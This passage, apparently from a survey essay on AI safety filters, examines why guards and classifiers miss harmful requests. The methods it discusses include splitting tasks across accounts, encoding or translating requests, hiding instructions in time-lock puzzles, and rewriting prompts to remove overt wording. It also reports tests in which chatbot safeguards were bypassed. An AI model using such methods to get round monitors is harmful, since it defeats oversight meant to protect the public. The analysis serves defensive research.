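The larger model gained much more from the history, perhaps because it was better at connecting the requests. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping only the most recent ones, which lets a user push earlier requests out of the history by asking many harmless questions. But large numbers of harmless questions still raised the false-positive rate considerably. The users were simulated, with histories of 10 to 400 requests, and real customers may have more varied interests.

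This approach assumes that the service can tell which requests come from the same person. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a filter can't always work this out from the requests. Three people who never meet might each ask for one part of a project, or one person might ask for the same three parts through three accounts and combine the answers. If the service sees identical requests and account details in both cases, any filter has to treat them the same way.

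The tasks in their experiments have about four parts on average. If a filter can't distinguish harmful requests for these parts from harmless ones, and is allowed to refuse only 1% of the harmless ones, it will also refuse only 1% of the harmful ones. All four parts will then get through about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

A filter can do better if honest customers keep using recognisable accounts and attackers use new ones. However, Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from each refusal. They tested ten filters on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. None stopped the attacks while refusing no more than 1% of those harmless requests and no more than 0.5% of ordinary traffic. The result depends on attackers being able to get new accounts that the service can't link together. A service could prevent this by making new accounts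 expensive or checking identities.

### The price of a larger unit

More context can give a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guards on agents' runs and counted a whole run as unsafe if a guard flagged any exchange between the user and the agent. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless run with 50 exchanges has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, chance of a false alarm. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the chance would probably be lower, but still above 1%.

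Judging the whole run at once avoids this multiplication, but the run may be too long for the classifier to read. ShieldGemma can read only 8,192 tokens, which was too few for some runs in AgentDoG's tests. Reading more text also takes more computing, although a classifier can store its work on the earlier text and reuse it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this let the exchange classifier keep the request in its context without much extra computing.

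Waiting for context causes delays too. Sun and colleagues point out that a filter that needs to read the answer must either hold back the first words or show the user text it can't take back. Constitutional Classifiers show the text as it arrives, so the user has already received everything before the stop. In the first prototype, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report initially look like a universal jailbreak.

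A single mistake can do more damage when a filter tracks accounts. In the design by Brown and colleagues, a flag blocks all of the user's later requests. A toxicologist with a long account history could easily have 30 requests that look alarming when a filter selects and groups them. If several people share an account, their unrelated questions may also look like one project.

The service also has to store these requests, and a person's 30 most suspicious questions are likely to include some about illness, crime or abuse that they would least want anyone else to read. Checking identities would make it harder to spread a project over several accounts, but it would also attach a name to those questions and exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are.

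## Requests in a form the filter cannot read

A filter can miss a harmful request written in a form it can't read, even if it receives the whole conversation. The form might be a rare language, an unusual notation or text inside an image. A request is encoded if the protected model can recover its meaning but the filter can't, so the same text can be encoded for one filter and plain to another.

Suppose a shop's chatbot can read Welsh but its filter can read only English. One customer asks in Welsh for a refund, and another asks in Welsh how to forge a receipt. The filter can't distinguish the two requests, but the chatbot can answer both. If the chatbot couldn't read Welsh either, it couldn't help with the forgery, and the filter's weakness would do little damage.

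Indirect wording is a different problem. In Karne's experiments, the guards could read the softened requests but misclassified many of them. A developer can tell the two problems apart by translating a missed request into English, keeping it just as direct or indirect, and running the filter again. If the filter now flags the request, it had failed to read the original; otherwise, the fault is in how it classifies requests it can read.

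### Why models can read more than their safeguards

The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied the refusals that a model learns in safety training. Pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so a model learns to understand many forms of text in which it has never seen a refusal. When a harmful request arrives in one of those forms, the model may follow it like any other instruction. The paper calls this mismatched generalization.

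A filter less capable than the model it protects can't recognise a threat in a form that only the model understands. "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" therefore argues for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model. The paper also predicts that larger models will not solve the problem and might make it worse. GPT-4 could follow requests in one form that the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand, and it sometimes answered harmful ones.

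This evidence is indirect because outsiders could not inspect the models' training data. The models are also more than three years old, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports more recent support for the same explanation.

### The gap between languages

If safety training covers English best, models should be safest in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* with 315 prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Javanese. They collected ten responses to each prompt from each of 61 configurations of models from five families, about 1.9 million responses in all. The prompts were translated but not otherwise disguised. Like Wei's team, they measured the models' own refusals.

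A model might fail in Javanese because it is unsafe in general, because it handles Javanese badly, or because one particular prompt is harder to recognise as harmful in Javanese. To separate these causes, the researchers used a statistical model from educational testing:

probability of a safe response = σ(*a* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]).

Here σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is *θ*, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is *β*, the general difficulty of the language is *γ*, and *τ* is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor *a* measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In a hypothetical case where *a* = 1, *θ* = 2, *β* = −1 and the other terms are zero, the probability of a safe response is 95%. If *γ* is 0.5 and *τ* is 1 in another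 language, the probability falls to 82%.

The results only partly fit the simple account. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A check found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of Grok's responses, so the gap isn't simply a failure to understand Bengali. The researchers don't know why English was worse, but developers' different aims for helpfulness and safety may be part of the reason.

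After allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, both rarer languages, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although a few bad translations caused extreme values, including one that turned a phrase about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Such mismatches are therefore a plausible cause, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

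Separate filters show a clearer gap. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to measure how well each guard model ranked hateful messages without slurs or insults above harmless messages that resemble hate. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for five of the eleven languages. The last column is the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers.

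| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guards did much better in nine languages but barely better than chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, although PolyGuard's training covered both. All three guards were built to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech, so the scores may understate how well they do their usual job. That doesn't explain why they did so much worse in Arabic than in English. Chatbots can read Arabic, and GPT-4.1-mini showed no sign of misunderstanding any Arabic prompt in the study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues.

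A low false-positive rate can hide this weakness. The small Qwen3Guard missed 72% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi, compared with only 15% in English. But it also flagged fewer of the harmless messages in romanised Hindi (23%, compared with 41% in English), so someone who looked only at false alarms might think it treated Hindi speakers best.

### Can a filter judge every text by its meaning?

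Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter, however capable, can do this perfectly. They start with programs, which chatbots can read and write. Whether a program is permissible depends on what it does when it runs, and any useful rule permits some behaviours and forbids others. Under Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, this makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can give the right verdict on every program.

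A filter can still be right about most programs. It can block every harmful program by blocking all those it can't verify as harmless, but it would then block many harmless ones too. Glukhov's team acknowledge that the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Virus scanners face the same theoretical limit, and people still find them useful.

Their next theorem is about filters on answers of limited length. It has three premises:

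- The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes to its answer.
- If a text is forbidden, a transformed version is forbidden too, provided that the user can reverse the transformation.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. For any permitted text, some reversible transformation produces it from a forbidden text. The user might know that transformation and recover the forbidden text, so the filter would have to forbid the permitted text too. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or forbid everything.

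In the proof, a filter must forbid any text that could have a hidden meaning, whereas a real filter can consider how likely that meaning is. An answer about kettles could stand for something else, but without instructions to disguise the answer, there is little reason to suspect it. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that check an answer together with its question, or those that read the model's internal state. Glukhov and colleagues list both as limitations.

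They also argue that someone can get a forbidden text by asking for its harmless parts in separate conversations, much like the split projects that Sun and colleagues studied. But the person has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. For example, a chatbot that lists the alphabet has supplied every letter of a forbidden text without revealing any of its content. The argument is strongest when the parts contain most of the difficult knowledge. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes the same point about knowledge and concludes that effective defenses will make models less useful to harmless users.

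Glukhov's team recommends treating this as a computer security problem. A company could give trusted users and data sources different permissions from untrusted ones, or limit a model to requests and answers approved in advance. Approved lists offer strong control but remove most of a chatbot's usefulness.

### Can a fast filter protect a slower model?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that use much less computing than the model. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let someone quickly seal a message that nobody can open without a long calculation.

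The best-known puzzle starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *r* = 2, *t* = 5 and *n* = 33, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Nobody knows a way to skip steps without the primes, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the previous result. But someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. The five squarings amount to raising 2 to the power 32, and 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so raising 2 to the power 12 gives the same answer, 4. The shortcut saves an enormous amount of work when *t* is very large.

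In the proof, an attacker seals a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter has too little time to solve it and so cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe.
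- The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in.
- The model is one that looks for hidden puzzles, opens them and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to today's chatbots. For any source of varied innocent prompts, the proof constructs a model that no fast filter can protect, but it doesn't show that any model in use behaves this way. An ordinary model would have to learn the procedure in training or receive instructions for it, and a filter might be able to read those instructions. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone exploited them, as in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took more than $60 million.

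Other kinds of filter also have proven limits. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter with far more time can't recognise the harmful prompts. Filters that rewrite prompts can also fail if the hidden message survives the rewriting. Another theorem shows how to construct harmful outputs that no efficient filter can recognise, even one that runs for longer than the model. But no efficient program can solve the puzzle that hides the content in those outputs, so an ordinary user could not read it either. That theorem is therefore more relevant to a complicated plan whose bad effects nobody can foresee than to instructions that a user wants to follow.

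Ball's team conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that intelligence is inseparable from judgement. This goes further than the theorems, which rule out only a guarantee that covers every possible model. A filter can still stop most of the attacks that people try, and the main theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing as the model. Ball's team object that such a filter would itself need to be made safe. The theorem also doesn't cover an activation probe, even though a probe takes very little computing, because it uses the model's internal workings.

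### Converting text to a standard form

A common defense is to undo the disguise before the filter reads the text. A program can replace lookalike letters, remove invisible characters and reverse known encodings. This works only if the developer has anticipated the disguise. The defense in *The Framing Gap* (2026) stopped every leak in the encodings its developers had anticipated but let a third of leaks through in encodings held back for testing. Someone can also layer several encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) did not test layered encodings but suggests decoding repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the text again after each pass.

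A language model can decode forms that nobody has written a rule for. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the protected model itself transcribe any text in an image and restate the request in plain words. A guard then checked the restatement. They tested five guards and two small vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, using 100 harmful requests in eleven forms.

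Without transcription, guards that read only text blocked none of the requests in images, because they never received them. Transcribing the requests raised the share blocked to between 67% and 90%, but the guards also blocked more harmless images. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 percentage points more of the harmful images and 9 points more of the harmless ones, while the increases for WildGuard were 84 and 69 points.

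Restating the request could also remove evidence of harm. WildGuard blocked 92% of the harmful images when it read the raw transcript, but only about 69% when it read the model's plain-word decoding. For one text-based form, guards blocked 43% of the requests as submitted and 18% to 27% after decoding, compared with 97% when the same requests were written in plain language.

An attacker needs only one form that works. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of the eleven forms.

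| Defense | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 94 |
| Best guard alone | 66 | 82 |
| Best guard after transcription and decoding | 68 | 70 |

With the best guard alone, the average form succeeded 17% to 20% of the time. If eleven forms each succeeded independently 20% of the time, 91% of requests would get through in at least one form. The real figures are lower because the successes overlapped, but the average still greatly understates the risk that a request will get through in some form.

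Checking the text both before and after decoding lowered the attack success rate to between 43% and 69%, but with most guards the systems then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. No combination kept both the attack success rate at or below 40% and the refusal rate for harmless requests below 70%. The harmless requests came from the hard part of OR-Bench, and InternVL3 refused 60% of them without any guard, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off as a property of the systems they tested, not a general limit.

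### Using a filter as capable as the model

A filter built on a model as capable as the protected one should be able to read whatever the protected model can. For this to work, the developer must be able to afford the filter, and its safety training must cover the forms it can read. The guards' results in Arabic suggest that a bigger model is not enough. Even a copy of the protected model might understand an unusual request without having been trained to judge requests in that form.

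Developers can widen the training instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained in 46 languages on examples translated from English. The translation instructions require each language's usual script and exclude romanised Hindi, so this training would miss one of the forms that other guards handle worst. *CREST* (2025) trains a guard on only 13 well-resourced languages, chosen to represent groups of similar ones, in the hope that it will work in 100.

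Neither approach can prepare a filter for a private code. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, and a customer could use this to teach the model an encoding that no filter has seen. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested defenses on seven models fine-tuned in this way and six fine-tuned for harmless purposes. A separate leading model, told to watch for encoded messages, did worse than activation probes at every false-positive rate.

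### Reading the model's internal state

Activation probes avoid the difference in reading ability between the filter and the protected model because they use the protected model's own activations. In the fine-tuning study, probes detected harmful requests with over 99% accuracy, including in encodings they were not trained on, with false-positive rates described as low to moderate.

In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer of Llama 3.3 whose representation of meaning depends least on language. For each layer, they measured how much more similar the activations were for a sentence and its translation than for unrelated sentences. They then trained a small classifier on the layer with the largest difference. The classifier checked a test set in 0.04 seconds, while the next fastest guard took 4.85 seconds.

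Average accuracy was 86% over 53 natural languages and 73% over 20 artificial encodings. But several of the test sets contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is just recall and doesn't count false alarms. On two translated sets with both harmful and harmless text, accuracy was 77% and 75%.

The classifier generally did better in languages that the model understood better. Verma and colleagues warn that the classifier may miss harm in text that the model doesn't understand. This weakness is less serious than a similar one in a separate filter, because a model that can't understand a request is less able to help with it.

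A probe can misclassify a request even when it can process the form, as happened with the probes that tracked a request's wording. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe that separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93. It blocked none of the prompts from an attack designed against it, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range. The attack used readable English, the protected model was an old 7-billion-parameter model, and the simulated attacker knew exactly how the probe worked. Outside attackers would usually know less.

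### Checking the finished answer

An output classifier can catch harm in a plain-language answer even when it can't read the request. But the user may also ask for the answer in a form the classifier can't read. A classifier that reads the request and the answer together can help only if it understands at least one of them or recognises that the user has asked for a disguise.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a guard that checked both requests and answers. It lowered the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a different attack succeeded 19% of the time with far less searching. Both attacks used readable text, so the guard would probably do worse on encoded answers.

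### Refusing what the filter can't read

A developer can also have the filter refuse any text that looks unreadable, which usually means text with perplexity above a threshold. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the text's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1/200 it is 200.

This assumes that disguised text looks strange and honest text doesn't. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report from Google, found that the method worked extremely well on attacks made of meaningless characters but not on attacks that people could read. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a similar filter had no detectable effect on an attack written in fluent sentences.

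Harmless text often looks strange too. Google's report warns of false alarms on computer code, web addresses and mathematics. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) found that perplexity also varies between programming languages. A filter with a single threshold would therefore refuse some programmers more often than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their filters to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless text.

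Suppose 2% of a million harmless requests contain specialist notation, and a filter refuses 30% of those and 1% of the rest. It refuses 15,800 requests, 6,000 of which contain the notation. The overall refusal rate of 1.6% can look tolerable even though the rate is far higher for the small group that uses the notation. A chemist may be able to rewrite a formula in words, with some extra time and loss of precision, but someone who writes only a rare language can't rewrite a request in one the filter reads.

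Some systems can ask a person instead of refusing. *ClawGuard* (2026), a defense for AI agents, holds heavily obscured commands until the user approves them. This can protect a user from instructions that someone else has hidden in a web page, if the user can tell what the command does. It offers no protection when the user wants the harmful result.

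## Whether filtering by meaning solves the problem

The case for semantic filters is that word lists and crude classifiers fail because they react to the surface of a text, whereas language models can now work out what most texts mean. Developers should therefore use language models to judge texts. Good evidence supports this, as recent models score above 95% on HateCheck, a test containing quotations and negations that most classifiers got wrong in 2020.

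The conclusion follows only if five premises hold:

- The text that the filter reads contains the harmful meaning.
- The filter is able to recover that meaning.
- Its training taught it to judge by meaning and not by a shortcut.
- The developer can afford to run it on everything.
- It keeps working when people change how they write.

### Meaning that is not in the text

Even a filter that interprets meaning well can't use information it doesn't have. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a general version of this for filters that check AI agents' actions. With fixed information, each miss rate has a minimum false-alarm rate that no rule or combination of filters can beat. More information can lower this minimum, but doesn't always.

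The theorem describes the best possible filter. Most real filters are much worse, so a more capable model can still help. The theorem also assumes that the filter doesn't affect which actions come next. But an agent may try something else after it is blocked, so error rates measured on recorded actions may change once the filter is running.

Developers can often supply the missing context, as Anthropic did by having its exchange classifier evaluate each answer together with its question. Training data is harder to filter because its effect depends on the model that learns from it. Even researchers who read whole datasets predicted the effects only a little better than guessing.

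### Errors on text the filter can read

Kramár and colleagues tested two general language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as filters for requests to help with cyberattacks and compared them with activation probes. Their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts for the two models and for the probe the researchers selected.

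| Requests | Flash | Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary coding | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless: security questions that resemble attacks | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Harmful: short | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| Harmful: inside very long prompts | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| Harmful: spread over several turns | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 |
| Harmful: altered with publicly known attacks | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
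| Harmful: rewritten by a language model | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 |

Flash missed 9% of the harmful questions about hacking and Pro missed 16%, even though both language models can read a short question. The team suspects that some of these misses are labeling errors. Hacking questions are also hard to classify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

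Pro is the more capable model, but it missed more attacks of every kind than Flash did. It also raised fewer false alarms, so the two models probably differ in caution as well as understanding. The team tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement.

The impossibility results rule out a perfect filter, but errors like these occur in readable English, without any cryptography.

### What a written policy and reasoning add

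A guard that receives a written policy doesn't have to infer the rules from labelled examples, so it should be less likely to learn a shortcut. Karne's results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard give this idea mixed support. Explicitness affected that model least, but it caught fewer of the blunt requests than the guards trained on labelled examples.

gpt-oss-safeguard also did worse on the 71 directly worded requests that Gemma answered. It caught 39% of them, compared with 69% for Qwen3Guard and 73% for WildGuard.

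The test may explain part of the problem. Karne gave gpt-oss-safeguard the policy written for Llama Guard, and a policy written for these requests might have worked better. The threshold also had to limit false alarms to 1%, which is difficult for a guard whose scores cluster near the maximum. The results therefore show that having a written policy doesn't guarantee that a guard applies it consistently, but they don't show that such a policy is useless.

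Reasoning before the verdict may help with some distinctions, since it was part of the prompt that reduced GPT-4's false alarms on counterspeech. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned first, and its weighted error in Google's test was 2.21%, slightly higher than Flash's 2.04%. Because the team had requested the minimum amount of reasoning and the two models differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't settle whether longer reasoning would help, though it would certainly cost more.

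### Typos and unfamiliar datasets

A few typing mistakes should make almost no difference to a filter that judges only by meaning. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested this in *Latent Undertow* with probes that read the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the simplest probe, which read only the last token of the user's message, caught 97.4% of malicious prompts when the text was clean and 85.4% when it contained about three small errors, such as a wrong letter or a missing question mark.

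A typo changes the model's activations sharply at the affected token, but the effect fades within about ten tokens. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos near the end of a message. Probes that combine many tokens avoid this problem but can fail when typos occur throughout the text. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each kind of probe lost. The last column is a stress test, since few people mistype every second word.

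| What the probe reads | A few errors, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average of the whole message, after a small neural network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, weighting or selecting tokens | up to 0.5 | about 3.8 |

Adding a short fixed text after the user's message let the last-token probe read a position past the disturbance, which reduced the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. Training the probe on text with typos instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

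The probes had a more serious weakness that appeared even without typos. The researchers had trained and tested them on a mixture of 29 public datasets. On datasets left out of training, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. The probes had apparently learned features of particular datasets along with signs of malicious intent.

Long prompts can cause a similar failure. In Google's tests, a probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts, probably because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, scores short stretches of text and uses the highest score. It missed only 3%. Another probe, trained on long prompts, missed about 1%, but its training cost 22 times as much.

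### Test sets with overt wording

A high score on a test set is weak evidence of understanding if the harmful examples are easy to recognize from their wording. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examines AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. The requests repeatedly name the crime, and some add phrases such as "without getting caught". Many are also near copies of each other. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests had no close match in the set, compared with nearly 94% of problems in a same-sized sample of school mathematics problems.

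Such repetition makes a test less informative than its size suggests. A model that refuses one request about a particular crime will probably refuse ten near copies, and each refusal raises its score.

Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the overt wording but keep the aim and the details. They sent both versions to ten models and had a language model judge whether the answers were harmful and practical. The table gives the average percentage of requests that got such an answer.

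| Test set | Original wording | Overt wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9 | 87.5 |
| HarmBench | 10.6 | 79.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5 | 88.1 |

The increase is too large to dismiss, but trigger words may not explain all of it. The rewriting also changed the setting of some requests, which could affect a model's answer even if the vocabulary stayed the same. Karne's experiment, in which people checked that the versions were equivalent requests, is better evidence about the effect of wording.

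Both experiments measured refusals by the models themselves. Developers test guards on the same collections, so a guard can also score well by recognising overt wording. Karne proposes writing both harmful and harmless examples at every level of directness, which could improve test sets as well as training data.

In *The AI safety illusion*, Golchin (2026) goes further and argues that AI companies' internal tests probably have the same flaw. Golchin infers this because developers reported that their models were reasonably safe, yet the models failed once the overt wording was gone. This evidence is indirect, since a company could have realistic internal tests and still release a model that fails some of them, or its tests could miss these attacks for another reason.

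Counting words in test sets can't show how often real attackers write so openly. Some people who want to do harm do ask bluntly, and a filter that stops them is useful, but a developer can learn little from it about those who ask less directly.

### The price at scale

As a rule of thumb, a language model uses two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on one. A developer who filters all pretraining text with a model as large as the one being trained therefore adds about a third to the computation. A filter one-hundredth that size adds about 0.3%, and the developer can reuse its labels for later models. The extra computation is acceptable for pretraining if a fairly small model can identify harmful meaning.

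Kramár and colleagues point out that filtering live traffic with a model comparable to the one being protected could double the cost. They avoid most of that cost by running a probe first and sending only about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination may also be more accurate than Flash alone, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

But Flash never sees the other 92% of requests, so its understanding can't help with the harmful ones that the probe passes.

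### When people adapt

In one of Google's tests, a language model rewrote each harmful request once to make its aim less obvious. The team kept only the rewritten requests that still got harmful answers. Flash missed 21% of these, and the selected probe missed 42%. A method that tried repeatedly and learned from failures worked no better than the single rewrite. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

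In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan an attack on people or the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the information with experts and through their own research and surveillance. It was not new, but assembling it without the chatbots might have taken weeks or months.

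The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, which included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, depending on the platform. The investigators got past them with common techniques. The safeguards therefore detected some sign of harm in every case, but detecting it once was not enough to stop a person who kept trying.

The tests don't give a failure rate. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators ran one test per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result. The published findings also don't separate filters from the models' own refusals, so they can't show whether a better semantic filter would have helped. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests.

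### Do more layers make up for the misses?

Adding a second filter helps only if it catches harmful requests that the first one misses. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the requests get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, 20% still get through.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If both layers miss a share *p*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

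*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, three times what independence would give.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this correlation for seven layers around an old 7-billion-parameter model. They attacked each layer separately and recorded which of 100 harmful tasks got through. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs of layers that did not include the guard model.

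The defense layers seemed to fail together mainly because the model performed some harmful tasks more readily than others, not because the layers shared a weakness. Even with no defense, two runs of the same attack had an average correlation of 0.62. The revised version of the study corrects an earlier statement that the defenses failed on the same inputs, since the attacks had used different prompts against each layer.

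The researchers then attacked the layers together. Without the guard, the other six let through 57% of the attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. Multiplying the six layers' separate rates would have predicted about 14%. Five of the six had hardly reduced the attack's success on their own, so they had little protection to add. The guard alone let through 3%, and all seven layers let through 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

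The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. Only 60 of these prompts were refused by at least one layer when tested alone. The combination caused additional refusals because some layers changed what the model or the next layer received. Developers have to test the assembled system, because results for its parts can overstate its protection and understate its false alarms.

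Karne compared pairs of filters without an attacker, using the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless prompts can flag up to 2% together, so part of any gain from pairing them may come from the extra false alarms. The best pair let through 108 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153. But that pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and when gpt-oss-safeguard flagged the same share, it let through 116 requests, only eight more than the pair.

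Karne tested combinations of seven filters, holding each combination to a 1% false-positive rate. Flagging a request whenever either of two filters flagged it never beat the best single filter, and averaging two filters' scores beat it for only one of the 21 pairs. Using all seven filters together was worse than using gpt-oss-safeguard alone, because each filter needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined false-positive rate within 1%. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two filters missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

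### What keyword rules still do well

A layer of filtering is more useful if it works differently from the others, even if it is crude. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters on 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer consisted of 174 rules that matched patterns in the text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table gives the percentage of harmful actions that got past each of two pairs of layers.

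| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4 and 10.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Two language models | 10.5 and 10.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

A language model paired with rules let through about a quarter as many harmful actions as two language models paired together. Both layers read the same text, so this doesn't contradict Ray's theorem. The language model hadn't used all the information available to it, and the rules caught much of what it missed. Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the models' misses, but the data weren't enough to establish that the two were independent.

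The rules did much worse on 87 harmful actions involving mostly cloud services and other areas they did not cover, missing 53%. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's overall misses by a fifth, but the language models were already catching every additional action that mattered. Yang also did not test attackers who adapted, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

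Defenders of keyword stages can also cite *Deep Ignorance*, where adding a classifier after the word list did not lower the models' biology scores any further. Keyword rules cost almost nothing to run, show a developer exactly why they flagged a text and, unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, give the same result every time they check the same text.

What the system catches depends heavily on how the developer connects the rules to the semantic filter. In Yang's arrangement, the language model checks every action, so unlike the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, it can catch what the rules miss. This arrangement needs more computing and produces false alarms from both layers.

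### Controls that don't depend on reading correctly

Some harm can be limited without judging what a text means. Ray gives the example of an agent that sends emails and makes payments. A program can exactly enforce a daily limit on payments to one person, because it only has to add up the amounts. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers is harder to enforce, because it requires recognising personal information. However, the payment limit also blocks legitimate payments that exceed it and allows fraudulent ones that don't.

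Reviewing an account's activity over time can reveal a project that no single request shows. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes a hacking campaign in which Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small, harmless-looking tasks and presented them as security testing. A reviewer who saw all the activity on the account would have had a better chance of recognising the pattern, though legitimate security testing produces a similar one.

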